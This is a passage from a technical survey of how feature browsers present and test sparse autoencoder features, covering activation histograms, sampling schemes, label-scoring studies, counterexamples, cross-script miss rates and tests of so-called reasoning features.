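falls steadily from zero. On a logarithmic strength axis, the same data follow $(x/\mu)\,e^{-x/\mu}$, which rises to a peak at $x = \mu$ and then falls. A logarithmic axis for the counts has a different effect. It makes the rare strong activations visible, but a bar for 1,000 tokens is then only three times as tall as a bar for 10.

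The treatment of zeros and near-zeros can also mislead readers. Because of the JumpReLU, histograms for Gemma Scope features are empty between zero and the feature's threshold. If the program keeps the zeros, this range looks like a gap between two humps. Designers also have to decide whether to include activations on the marker that opens each text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* discarded these activations for Gemma because the SAEs were reportedly not trained on the marker. If a browser kept them, a feature that fired on every opening marker would have a density of at least 0.78% (one token in 128), and very strong activations there would squeeze all the others into the first few bins.

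Bricken and colleagues also weighted the histogram by multiplying each bar by its activation strength. In the exponential example, 63% of firings are weaker than the average, but they contribute only 26% of the total activation. From the counts alone, a reader would overestimate the weak firings' share of what the feature adds to the model's activations. The weighted histogram corrects this but, shown alone, makes weak firings look rarer than they are.

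### What the strongest examples leave out

Feature pages usually show the strongest activations first. For a feature with a density of 0.1%, the top 20 examples make up 0.6% of its firings in Neuronpedia's corpus, and would make up 0.06% in a corpus ten times as large. More data therefore makes a list of top examples less typical of the feature. The examples may also be nearly identical. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), a study of models made of many specialised subnetworks, found that the strongest contexts were often so similar that the explainer described their literal wording.

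The list also depends on the corpus, and the best demonstration of this predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early Google language model, using 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, two collections of Wikipedia sentences, and novels. For each neuron, they listed the ten sentences in each corpus that activated it most.

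"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" reports that neuron 221 appeared to have a clear meaning in every dataset it describes. The Quora sentences that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

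To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each of many sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus a set came from but not how the program had chosen it.

| How the program chose the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

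The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the corpora. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top examples was not evidence that a neuron was a meaningful unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes of the illusion. First, the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Second, similar sentences lie close together in that space, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to have something in common. Third, some annotators saw patterns more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 in 25. Unusual sentences also contributed. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of top activations in that dataset, but the illusion persisted without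 them.

Comparing activation values across corpora would have exposed some of these cases. In 62% of comparisons between two corpora, all ten top sentences from one corpus had weaker activations than all ten from the other, so a combined top-ten list would have left them out.

The figure of 2.5 patterns probably doesn't carry over to SAE features. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so every corpus has ten top-activating sentences even if the neuron's concept never occurs in it. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, and a corpus without its concept may produce no examples at all, which is useful to know. The advice to test an interpretation on several corpora applies to both, because a page that draws all its examples from web text doesn't show what a feature does in chatbot conversations.

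### Five sampling schemes

A browser can choose its examples in at least five ways. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, mostly weakly, with strengths up to 50. The table shows how each method would distribute about ten examples across strengths, using expected numbers where the choice is random.

| Activation strength | 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firings | 900 | 80 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
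| Top ten | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Uniform, ten random firings | 9.0 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Equal-count quantiles, one per tenth | 9.0 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Equal-width intervals, up to two each | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Importance sampling by squared strength | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Top-k sampling takes the $k$ strongest firings and leaves out the rest, here 99% of the total. Uniform sampling gives every firing the same chance of being chosen, so it represents the typical firing accurately but will usually miss the strongest ones.

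Equal-count quantile sampling ranks the firings by strength, divides them into groups of equal size and samples from each group. In this example, nine of the ten groups lie entirely between 0 and 10, so the samples are not spread evenly over the range of strengths. On average, the result is the same as with uniform sampling, but it varies less by chance. Ten uniform draws have a 35% chance of including nothing above 10, while one draw from each group always includes one such example.

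Equal-width intervals evenly divide the range of strengths instead of the firings. They over-represent strong activations. Here, the five firings above 30 provide three of the nine examples. These intervals best show whether the feature's meaning changes with strength, but they depend heavily on the maximum. One outlier at 500 would put all the other firings in the lowest tenth of the range.

Importance sampling draws each input with a chosen probability, here proportional to the square of its activation, and then weights it to correct for the uneven sampling. This covers strong activations without excluding weak ones. The examples alone misrepresent how common each activation strength is, so a page that uses this scheme should show the weights or the histogram next to them.

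Researchers often combine sampling schemes. *SAE Interprets MoE* gives the explainer the top five contexts and five random ones from the rest. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the protocol of the SAEBench benchmark, giving the explainer top examples plus importance-weighted ones. The protocol discards any feature with no activations outside the top group. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a study of SAEs for medical text, used quantiles and considered only features with at least 250 examples in 49 million tokens. If each example is a single firing, a feature at that limit would have about 16 firings in Neuronpedia's corpus, an average of fewer than two for each of ten strength ranges. Such minimum counts make it possible to sample from every range, but they exclude the rare features whose labels are hardest to check.

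### Ratings and labels from across the range

Bricken and colleagues suspected that their earlier work had relied too much on top examples, since many neurons with several meanings appear to have only one at the top of their range. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, they divided each feature's range into 11 equal-width intervals. One author, who did not know whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron, formed an interpretation from all the intervals and then scored individual intervals against it. He could give up to 14 points, based on his confidence in the interpretation, its specificity, and how well it agreed with the activating tokens and the promoted output tokens.

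One rater, who also worked on the project, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, because he typically couldn't form any hypothesis about a neuron. Among the features, intervals with stronger activations agreed better with the interpretation than weaker ones. The choice of rater can't easily explain such a large gap between features and neurons, but one project member's ratings are weak evidence for the exact scores. The features also came from a one-layer model, and larger models may contain features that are harder to describe.

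*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* tested whether the choice of examples changes the label. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B from top examples, random examples or examples from quantiles of activation strength. The test used the same mix of contexts where the feature fires and contexts where it doesn't as Neuronpedia's fuzzing score.

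| Examples given to the explainer | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score | Median embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (label from another feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels from random and quantile examples performed similarly, as expected from the comparison of sampling schemes. Labels from top examples were better at rejecting contexts where the feature was inactive but worse at recognising weak activations. Accuracy fell for all three kinds of label as activations became weaker, and it fell fastest for labels from top examples.

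The differences are small, and the test slightly favours the broader labels. Most of the firing contexts in the test are weak, and fuzzing and detection scores barely fall when a label fits too much text. With 500 features, the broader labels' advantage of 0.03 to 0.04 in fuzzing is probably real, but some of it may come from this bias. Labels written from top examples had the higher embedding score.

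Individual features show larger differences, in both directions. One feature fired on "buffer" but also on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The label from top examples described only the concept of a buffer and scored 0.80 in fuzzing. The label from the whole distribution mentioned the other words and scored 0.95. A second feature concerned food and leftovers. Its label from top examples scored 0.89. Given random examples, the explainer missed the pattern and wrote a label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57. No single scheme produced the better label for both features. A browser could store both labels with their scores for each strength range, which would give readers more information than the average.

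### A crowdsourced study of all activations

Most studies that ask people to rate labels show them only top examples, which measures only recall. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how well a label matches a neuron's activations across all inputs. They tested neurons from two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, on the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at 15 images at a time and selected those that contained the concept in the label.

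The measure was the Pearson correlation, one of the few metrics that had passed both of the group's earlier checks. Let $a_i$ be the neuron's activation on image $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. After subtracting the mean from each and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$, the correlation over the image set $D$ is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

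Computing it exactly requires rating every image, which would cost about $600 per label with three raters. A small uniform sample is cheap but usually useless. If a concept occurs in 1 image in 1,000, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing no example of it.

Importance sampling concentrates the ratings on the images that affect the sum most. The ideal probability of choosing an image is proportional to $|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$, but $\bar c_i$ is what the raters are supposed to find out. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used a cheap estimate $\hat c_i$ from SigLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image:

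$$q(x_i) \propto \left|\bar a_i\,\hat c_i + \varepsilon\right|, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.001$$

The small constant keeps every image in play. For a sample $S$ of $n$ images, the estimate of the correlation is then

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\bar a_i\,\bar c_i}{|D|\,q(x_i)}$$

If an image was ten times as likely to be sampled as it would be under uniform sampling, it counts for a tenth as much. The mean and standard deviation of the ratings need the same correction. In simulations and in a small trial with real raters, this method needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach a similar error. Sampling in proportion to $\bar a_i^2 + \varepsilon$, which requires no estimate of the concept, was less efficient but still much better than uniform sampling.

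In the trial, nine people rated each of 300 images for five neurons with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard", and 13% of their answers were wrong. For a concept that occurs in 50 of 50,000 images, a single rater with this error rate would correctly mark about 44 images and wrongly mark about 6,500, so simply averaging such answers would ruin the correlation.

Oikarinen and colleagues combined the answers with Bayes' rule. If $k$ of $m$ raters select an image, the error rate is $\eta$, and the prior probability that the concept is present is $\pi$, then the probability after the ratings is

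$$P(c = 1 \mid k) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

With $\eta = 0.13$ and a prior of 1%, two positive answers out of two raise the probability that the concept is present to only 31%, whereas a majority vote would treat it as definitely present. With a prior of 50%, the same answers give 98%. Taking the prior for each image from SigLIP cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. The formula assumes that raters err independently, so it cannot correct a misunderstanding they share.

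Together, the two methods cut the estimated cost of the main study from $108,000 to $720. The study covered 100 neurons from each classifier and five labelling methods, with 90 images per label and two raters per image. The trial suggested that the estimated correlations would be off by about 12% on average with the SigLIP prior and 16% with a uniform prior.

| Labelling method | How it works | Average correlation |
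|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts from a fixed list to the whole range of activations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations to concepts with an image-text model | 0.160 |
| MAIA | A language-model agent runs experiments on the neuron | 0.125 |
| INVERT | Searches dataset class labels for the best match | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language models describe the strongest images | 0.120 |

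Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations performed best because it was the only method optimised for the entire activation range, while methods based on language models produced overly specific labels from the most strongly activating images. Their explanation fits the results, but the study didn't vary the range separately, and the methods also differ in their concept lists and label consistency.

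SigLIP's several roles are another reason for caution. Linear Explanations, the winning method, used SigLIP to write its labels, and the study used SigLIP to choose images and, in half of the results, to set the prior. The prior alone is unlikely to have produced the ranking, because Linear Explanations also came first for both classifiers with the uniform prior. But its lead there was small. In ResNet-50, it scored 0.178 against 0.158 for the runner-up, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.013. The order of the last three methods is also uncertain. Even the best average correlation, 0.195, is low and corresponds to less than 4% of the variance in the activations.

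The ranking may not hold for SAE features. Oikarinen and colleagues expect methods based on language models to do better there because top examples describe such features more fully. The sampling method is easier to transfer, with a small text model in place of SigLIP, but it can overrate labels for rare features. Suppose a feature fires with constant strength on 1 input in 1,000, and its label fits all of these inputs plus an equal number on which the feature is silent. Even with perfect estimates of the concept, only about 0.1% of the formula's draws would be silent inputs that the label wrongly fits. A sample of 90 would usually contain none of them, so the label would look better than it is. A browser that uses this method would need a separate sample of silent texts.

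### Are weak activations only noise?

A defender of top examples can reply that weak activations don't matter much. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) bases a version of this argument on the encoder. Before the activation function, a feature's value is

$$z_i = \lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert \cos\theta_i + b_i$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's row of the encoder matrix, $\theta_i$ is the angle between that row and the model's activation vector $x$, and $b_i$ is the bias. For vectors of similar length, a small activation means that the input points less clearly in the direction the feature detects. The paper concludes that a small activation probably means the feature has not detected anything, and recommends a minimum threshold when evaluating features.

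Weak activations also have less effect on the model. A feature contributes $f_i(x)\,d_i$ to the reconstruction, so an activation of 1 adds a tenth as much as an activation of 10. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the effect on the output was nearly proportional to this contribution. They consider this plausible for larger models too, but say there is no conclusive argument for it. A later layer can respond sharply once its input passes some level, so a small contribution could have a large effect.

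But some weak activations that look like noise are correct. Bricken and colleagues compared a feature for DNA sequences with a simple rule that recognised strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The two often disagreed where the feature was weakly active. In all but two of the disagreements they displayed, the text was DNA that the rule had missed, for instance because of a space between triplets. These examples showed that the description was too narrow and how to improve it, and a threshold that removed weak activations would have hidden them.

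Other weak activations may come from an imperfect SAE. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction slightly off the ideal one would respond weakly to unrelated inputs. In a second model, trained with a different random seed, they found another Arabic-script feature that was more specific at low activations. This suggests that some of the first feature's weak firings on non-Arabic text were peculiar to that model or dictionary. The browser is still showing a feature that fires on such text, so a label that ignores these firings will predict the feature's behaviour less well.

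How much weak activations matter depends on the use. A label for the strong activations may be enough for someone who wants to know what a feature mostly adds to the model's output. Someone who counts the documents in which a feature is active needs a label that also covers the weak ones, because a barely active feature counts as much as a strongly active one. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which proposes statistical tests on SAE features in collections of text, ignores strength by default because researchers don't yet understand well what it measures. In such an analysis, the 63% of firings below the average in the exponential example would have 63% of the influence.

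A test without labels could help separate noise from a pattern that the label has missed. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a language model is given four texts on which a feature fires and one on which it doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. The four firing texts come from the same tenth of the feature's firings, ranked by strength, so the test gives a separate accuracy for each tenth. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. If accuracy is high among weak firings but the label fits few of them, the label is probably incomplete. If accuracy is near 20%, the model found no pattern in them, and a threshold that excludes them is easier to defend. A browser that applies a threshold should show it next to the density and recompute the density to match, since a feature with mostly weak firings could otherwise appear several times as common as the behaviour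 its label describes.

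## Counterexamples and live activation tests

An explanation score averages over many texts, whereas a counterexample is a single text for which the label gives the wrong prediction. Counterexamples can show readers what is wrong with a label as well as how often it fails.

A counterexample to a label can be a missed firing, where the feature fires on a text that the label doesn't fit, or a silent match, where the label fits the text but the feature stays inactive. Missed firings lower recall and are signs of a label that is too narrow, while silent matches lower precision and are signs of one that is too broad. A label for the wrong property tends to produce both. For example, if the "say 8" feature were labeled "citation numbers", it would probably fire just before the 8 in a street address (a missed firing) and stay inactive at a citation numbered 12 (a silent match).

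Texts that match the label but don't activate the feature are harder to interpret, because the feature itself may have gaps. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes one known cause, feature absorption. SAE training rewards having few active features, so a feature for mathematics may stop firing on algebra once the dictionary contains a separate algebra feature. The label "mathematics" is then wrong for algebra, but an explainer is unlikely to produce the accurate label, "mathematics except algebra".

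### Close negatives

Most explanation scores use random contexts where the feature is silent, which rarely expose a label that is too broad. Silent contexts that closely resemble the firing ones, called close negatives, are a harder test. Suppose close negatives make up 0.5% of a feature's silent contexts, and the label wrongly fits 40% of them but no other silent contexts. It then wrongly fits 0.2% of silent contexts overall. A test with 100 random silent contexts has an 82% chance of finding no errors, while a test with 20 close negatives would find eight on average.

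One way to find close negatives is to convert every sentence in the corpus into a vector, find the nearest neighbours of the sentences that activate the feature, and keep those that don't activate it. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) also propose choosing negatives by similarity. They argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. They report that close negatives are more effective at falsifying labels and expose biases in existing labelling methods.

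They also build each label from separate components instead of one phrase, and refine it over several rounds with a tree-based method. Both changes improved label quality in their tests. Components are useful because a counterexample may affect only one of them. The "buffer" feature described earlier, which also fired on "buffs" and "Buffy", could have one component for the concept of a buffer and another for words that begin with "buff". If the feature did not fire on a text about chemical buffers, that would count against the first component but not the second. A tree can keep several revisions of a label open at once, so one bad revision need not ruin the final label. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) take a related approach with SAGE, an agent that writes several explanations for a feature, designs experiments to test them and revises them.

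A score on close negatives doesn't estimate precision in ordinary text. In the example above, the label fails on 40% of the close negatives but on only 0.2% of all silent contexts. A browser that shows both rates should also show how common the close negatives are, so that readers can combine the two. The choice of similarity measure also affects which close negatives are found. Vectors for whole sentences mostly capture the topic, so they may miss sentences that share a trigger word with the firing texts but are about something else.

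### Generated text and feature sensitivity

A language model can write new test sentences, whereas retrieval finds only those already in the corpus. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* uses generated text to test features without relying on labels. GPT-4.1-mini receives 15 short excerpts that activate a feature, ten from among the strongest activations and five chosen by importance sampling, and writes ten new texts that share their pattern. For a feature that fires on "resource" in programming text, one new text is a question about how to configure the resource directory of a web application. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

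Leaving the label out of the prompt separates gaps in the feature from mistakes in its description. In preliminary experiments, adding automatic labels also made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

The main test used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 were common enough to test and fired reliably on shortened excerpts. Most of these had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Eight features with scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero, meaning none of the ten new texts activated them. The correlation between explanation score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

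With ten texts per feature, each sensitivity estimate is rough. A measured sensitivity of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, and some of the 82 features may have a true sensitivity above 0.5. Chance is a less likely explanation for the lowest group, because a feature that truly fires on 80% of such texts has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on two or fewer out of ten. For three of the eight features with zero sensitivity, the generated texts may have failed because they opened with the trigger, leaving no earlier context for the feature to respond to.

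Annotators also checked whether the failed texts resembled the originals by comparing 62 of them with excerpts that activated the feature, without knowing which texts were controls. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, compared with 83% of the 24 controls, which did activate the feature. These samples are too small to show a difference of four points, and at least one annotator was an author. People and language models may also overlook the same detail, such as a phrase a few words before the trigger. Such an oversight matters less for judging a label, because a label based on the same excerpts will probably fit the failed texts too, even though they don't activate the feature.

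Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The filter removed 51% of the sampled features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, so the comparison covers only a minority of features in the largest dictionaries. Among the features that passed the filter, silent matches seem to become more common as dictionaries grow.

### The same meaning in another script

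A label such as "Olympic athletes" doesn't mention a language, so a reader may expect the feature to fire on Olympic athletes in any language the model knows. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one into the other without loss, so only the script changes. But this is a large change for the model, which splits the two scripts into completely different tokens, as Karne noted in the earlier study *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026).

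The test set contains 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each sentence, and native speakers checked and corrected the paraphrases. Karne ran all versions through Gemma-3-27B and took labels from Neuronpedia. A feature entered the test for a given sentence if it fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and if a separate model judged that its label described content and not language or style. The miss rate for another version $c$ of the sentences is

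$$MR(c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\left[i \notin F(s_c)\right]$$

where $P$ is the set of pairs of a feature $i$ and a sentence $s$ that entered the test, and $F(s_c)$ is the set of features that fire on version $c$ of the sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
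| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian text about four times as often as reworded English. That ratio overstates the effect of language, because Karne selected features that fired on the English original, which favors the English paraphrase. The features missed Serbian about twice as often as Russian, which has a similar advantage. Comparing Serbian text in Cyrillic and Latin script avoids this problem, because neither version was used to select the features. At layer 53, the miss rate was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic as for Latin (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). At layer 16, there was no measurable difference.

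A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on three versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one. A feature labelled "diseases and conditions" missed only the Latin version of another sentence, so individual features don't always follow the average. Karne suggests the features work best on the languages and scripts the model saw most in training. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but the study didn't vary the training data.

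Karne recorded activations only on the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired on the skier's name mid-sentence but not at the end would count as a miss. The miss rates mainly describe the features, because the results depended little on the labels. Labels from Claude and Gemini led to almost the same ratio between the scripts, and including features with labels about style or language made no significant difference. The labels still mislead readers who assume that they apply to every language. A browser could warn these readers by listing the languages of the examples and tests next to the label.

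### Typed text and the activation-similarity matrix

A live test box lets users write their own counterexamples. The browser runs the typed text through the model and the SAE's encoder and shows the feature's activation on every token. For the "dashboard" feature, a user could type the earlier sentence about a car's warning light to help choose between the feature's two labels.

Users first need an idea of where the label might fail. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature browser that looks for such places automatically. It takes labels and excerpts from Neuronpedia and plots each excerpt as a point in an activation-similarity matrix. The vertical position is the excerpt's rank by maximum activation, and the horizontal position is its rank by similarity to the label. The browser computes this similarity from text vectors, as embedding scoring does.

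If the label is good, points on a plot of activation against similarity to the label should lie near the diagonal, because the excerpts most similar to the label should also activate the feature most. Points at the upper left have high activation but low similarity, so they may be firings that the label doesn't cover. Points at the lower right have high similarity but low activation, so they may be excerpts that match the label but activate the feature weakly or not at all.

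In the paper's main example, a user searches for "plant" and finds feature 983 at layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tokens that activate it most include "plant", "plants" and "planted", and most of the matrix fits the label, except for one point at the upper left. The user opens that excerpt and finds "plant" used to mean a factory. The user concludes that the feature mainly recognises the word "plant" but also associates it with vegetation. Typing more text containing the word seems to confirm this.

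Text that contains the word can't settle whether vegetation alone also activates the feature. A better set of tests varies the word and the meaning separately:

| Typed text | Prediction of "plants and plant-related topics" | Prediction of "the word 'plant'" |
|---|---|---|
| She watered the plant on the windowsill. | Fires | Fires |
| The car plant closed in March. | Silent | Fires |
| Ferns and moss covered the bank. | Fires | Silent |
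| The train left at noon. | Silent | Silent |

Only the two middle sentences distinguish the labels. Most users would probably try the first sentence, which would activate the feature under either label.

In another example from the paper, feature 9638 fired on entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not when tested on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that this feature was specific to entertainment franchises and that a neighbouring one, feature 6610, captured heroes in general. The lack of activation on the two traditional heroes supports the first conclusion. Supporting the second would require testing feature 6610 on the same names, which the paper's description of the example doesn't mention.

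The matrix is best used as a list of excerpts to read, because its ranks can be misleading. If 20 excerpts all fit a label perfectly, the program still ranks them from most to least similar, so the points may scatter far from the diagonal even if the label is correct. The similarity values are also rough. The excerpts come from 128-token segments, in which one word such as "plant" may have little influence on the vector, and embedding scores agreed least with human ratings in the comparison described earlier. If a browser takes all its excerpts from texts that activate the feature, the matrix can't contain a true silent match.

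### Testing features for reasoning

Some researchers have reported SAE features for reasoning. They usually select the features whose activations differ most between text in which a model reasons step by step and other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used counterexamples to test whether such features track reasoning or only the words that tend to accompany it, such as "wait" and "let".

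They first give a mathematical reason to expect the second. In their simplified model, the activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as a word, and $g$ is a random vector spread over $k-1$ other directions, which stands for the many ways to carry out the reasoning. The SAE pays a penalty of $\lambda$ times the size of each activation. The best solution then reduces every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. Since the cue has a single large coordinate, most of it survives. The rest consists of many small coordinates, and the expected energy (squared length) that survives is at most

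$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps 64% of its energy. The rest keeps at most 5.4% if it has 100 directions, and less than 0.01% if it has 400. Ma, Liang and colleagues present this as motivation for their experiments, since real SAE training is more complicated.

For the experiments, they took reasoning text from a set of mathematics problems and a set of general questions, both with written-out reasoning, and other text from the Pile. They cut the texts into pieces of 64 tokens and selected the 100 features with the largest standardised difference in activation. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text without reasoning. They measured the change with Cohen's $d$:

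$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{injected}} - \bar a_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The numerator is the difference in mean activation, and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the standard deviation within the two groups. The experiments used several ways of inserting single tokens, short sequences, or tokens with their usual context, and each feature was classified by its strongest response. The table adds up the 14 combinations in the main results, with 100 candidates each.

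| Class | Rule | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d \geq 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \leq d < 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \leq d < 0.5$, $p < 0.05$ | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Smaller or not significant | 26% |

The paper's headline range of 45% to 90% includes all three token-driven classes. The strictest class alone ranges from 23% to 66%. Choosing the strongest of several responses makes a feature more likely to be classed as token-driven. Cohen's $d$ measures the change relative to the spread of the activations, not to the level the feature reaches on reasoning text, so a feature can count as token-driven even if the inserted tokens activate it only weakly.

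The second test covered up to 20 context-dependent features from each combination, 248 in total. Gemini 3 Pro looked at the texts and tokens that activated a feature, proposed a pattern the feature might detect, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and it was valid if it activated the feature at more than half the maximum seen on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that had activated the feature, and it was valid if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three valid counterexamples of each kind, and Gemini then classified the feature.

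The analysis classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature, and 236 as something else with high confidence. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". They fired on non-reasoning text that contained these phrases and stayed inactive on reasoning that avoided them. The label "reasoning" was therefore both too broad and too narrow for these features, and a large difference in activation between reasoning and other text had not been enough to reveal the problem.

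A smaller experiment steered Gemma-3-12B with three of the top features. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% with two of the features and didn't change with the third. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The abstract describes these changes as minimal, which doesn't fit the largest drops. However, the drops don't show that the features represent reasoning, because steering strongly along any of many directions could disrupt the model's answers.

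The result of zero out of 248 is less decisive than it looks because the definition is strict and the search makes many attempts. If Gemini tried 30 paraphrases, a feature that fired on 90% of them would be expected to fail three times. The main experiments don't apply the same search to features with well-established labels, so they don't show how often it would reject a good label. They do refute the claim that these features fire whenever, and only when, the model processes reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by activation differences, and say that reasoning could be spread over many features or mixed with verbal cues in a single feature.

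### Costs and selective tests

The searches are slow. Ma, Liang and colleagues needed about two hours on one high-end graphics processor for each combination in the second test, or about six minutes per feature when they tested 20. At that rate, a dictionary of 131,072 features would take about a year and a half on one processor. The sensitivity test takes only one request to a language model per feature, so a browser could run it on many features and reserve the longer search for those that researchers want to use in a claim.

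Constructed text can also be unlike anything the model normally processes. Inserting "wait" into a news report tests whether the word is enough to activate the feature, but not how often this happens in ordinary text. Retrieved sentences avoid this problem because they come from a real corpus. A page that mixes the two should mark which counterexamples are constructed, and a constructed one is more convincing if a search of the corpus finds similar text.

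Showing only the failures can make any label look bad. A label that is right 99% of the time is expected to fail three times in 300 tests. A page that shows only those three failures would look the same as a page for a label that failed its first three tests. Readers need to see the number of tests as well as the failures.

Users of a test box can easily end up typing only examples that they expect to work. Five sentences about houseplants would all activate the "plant" feature, but the last four would add little evidence for the label. To counter this, a browser could have users mark the tokens where they expect the feature to fire before it shows the activations, then save every test with its prediction. It could also suggest at least one sentence that uses the trigger word in another sense and one that expresses the same meaning in different words. A note such as "fired on 4 of 5 uses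 of 'plant' for a factory and on 0 of 5 texts about ferns" would be more useful to the next reader than a list of successful tests.

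## Alternative labels and labels shared by many features

A second label helps readers test the first. If the two labels imply different activations on a text, running that text through the model and the SAE will produce evidence against at least one of them. Browsers also have to handle label collision, where several distinct features share the same label. The shared label can describe each feature correctly, but readers can't use it to tell the features apart.

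### Where rival labels come from

Changing only the explainer model can change a feature's label. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* labelling method gives the explainer the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly and the output tokens the feature most promotes. For feature 1 in the layer 0 dictionary of Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash used this method to write the label "con", while GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The excerpt shown beside both labels, "study population was non-consecutively included", fits either one.

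Stronger explainers usually write more accurate labels. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, with labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also trained an explainer that receives the feature's direction instead of excerpts. A language model wrote texts that fit each label, and generative accuracy measures how well those texts activate the feature. The table shows the results for two layers of each model.

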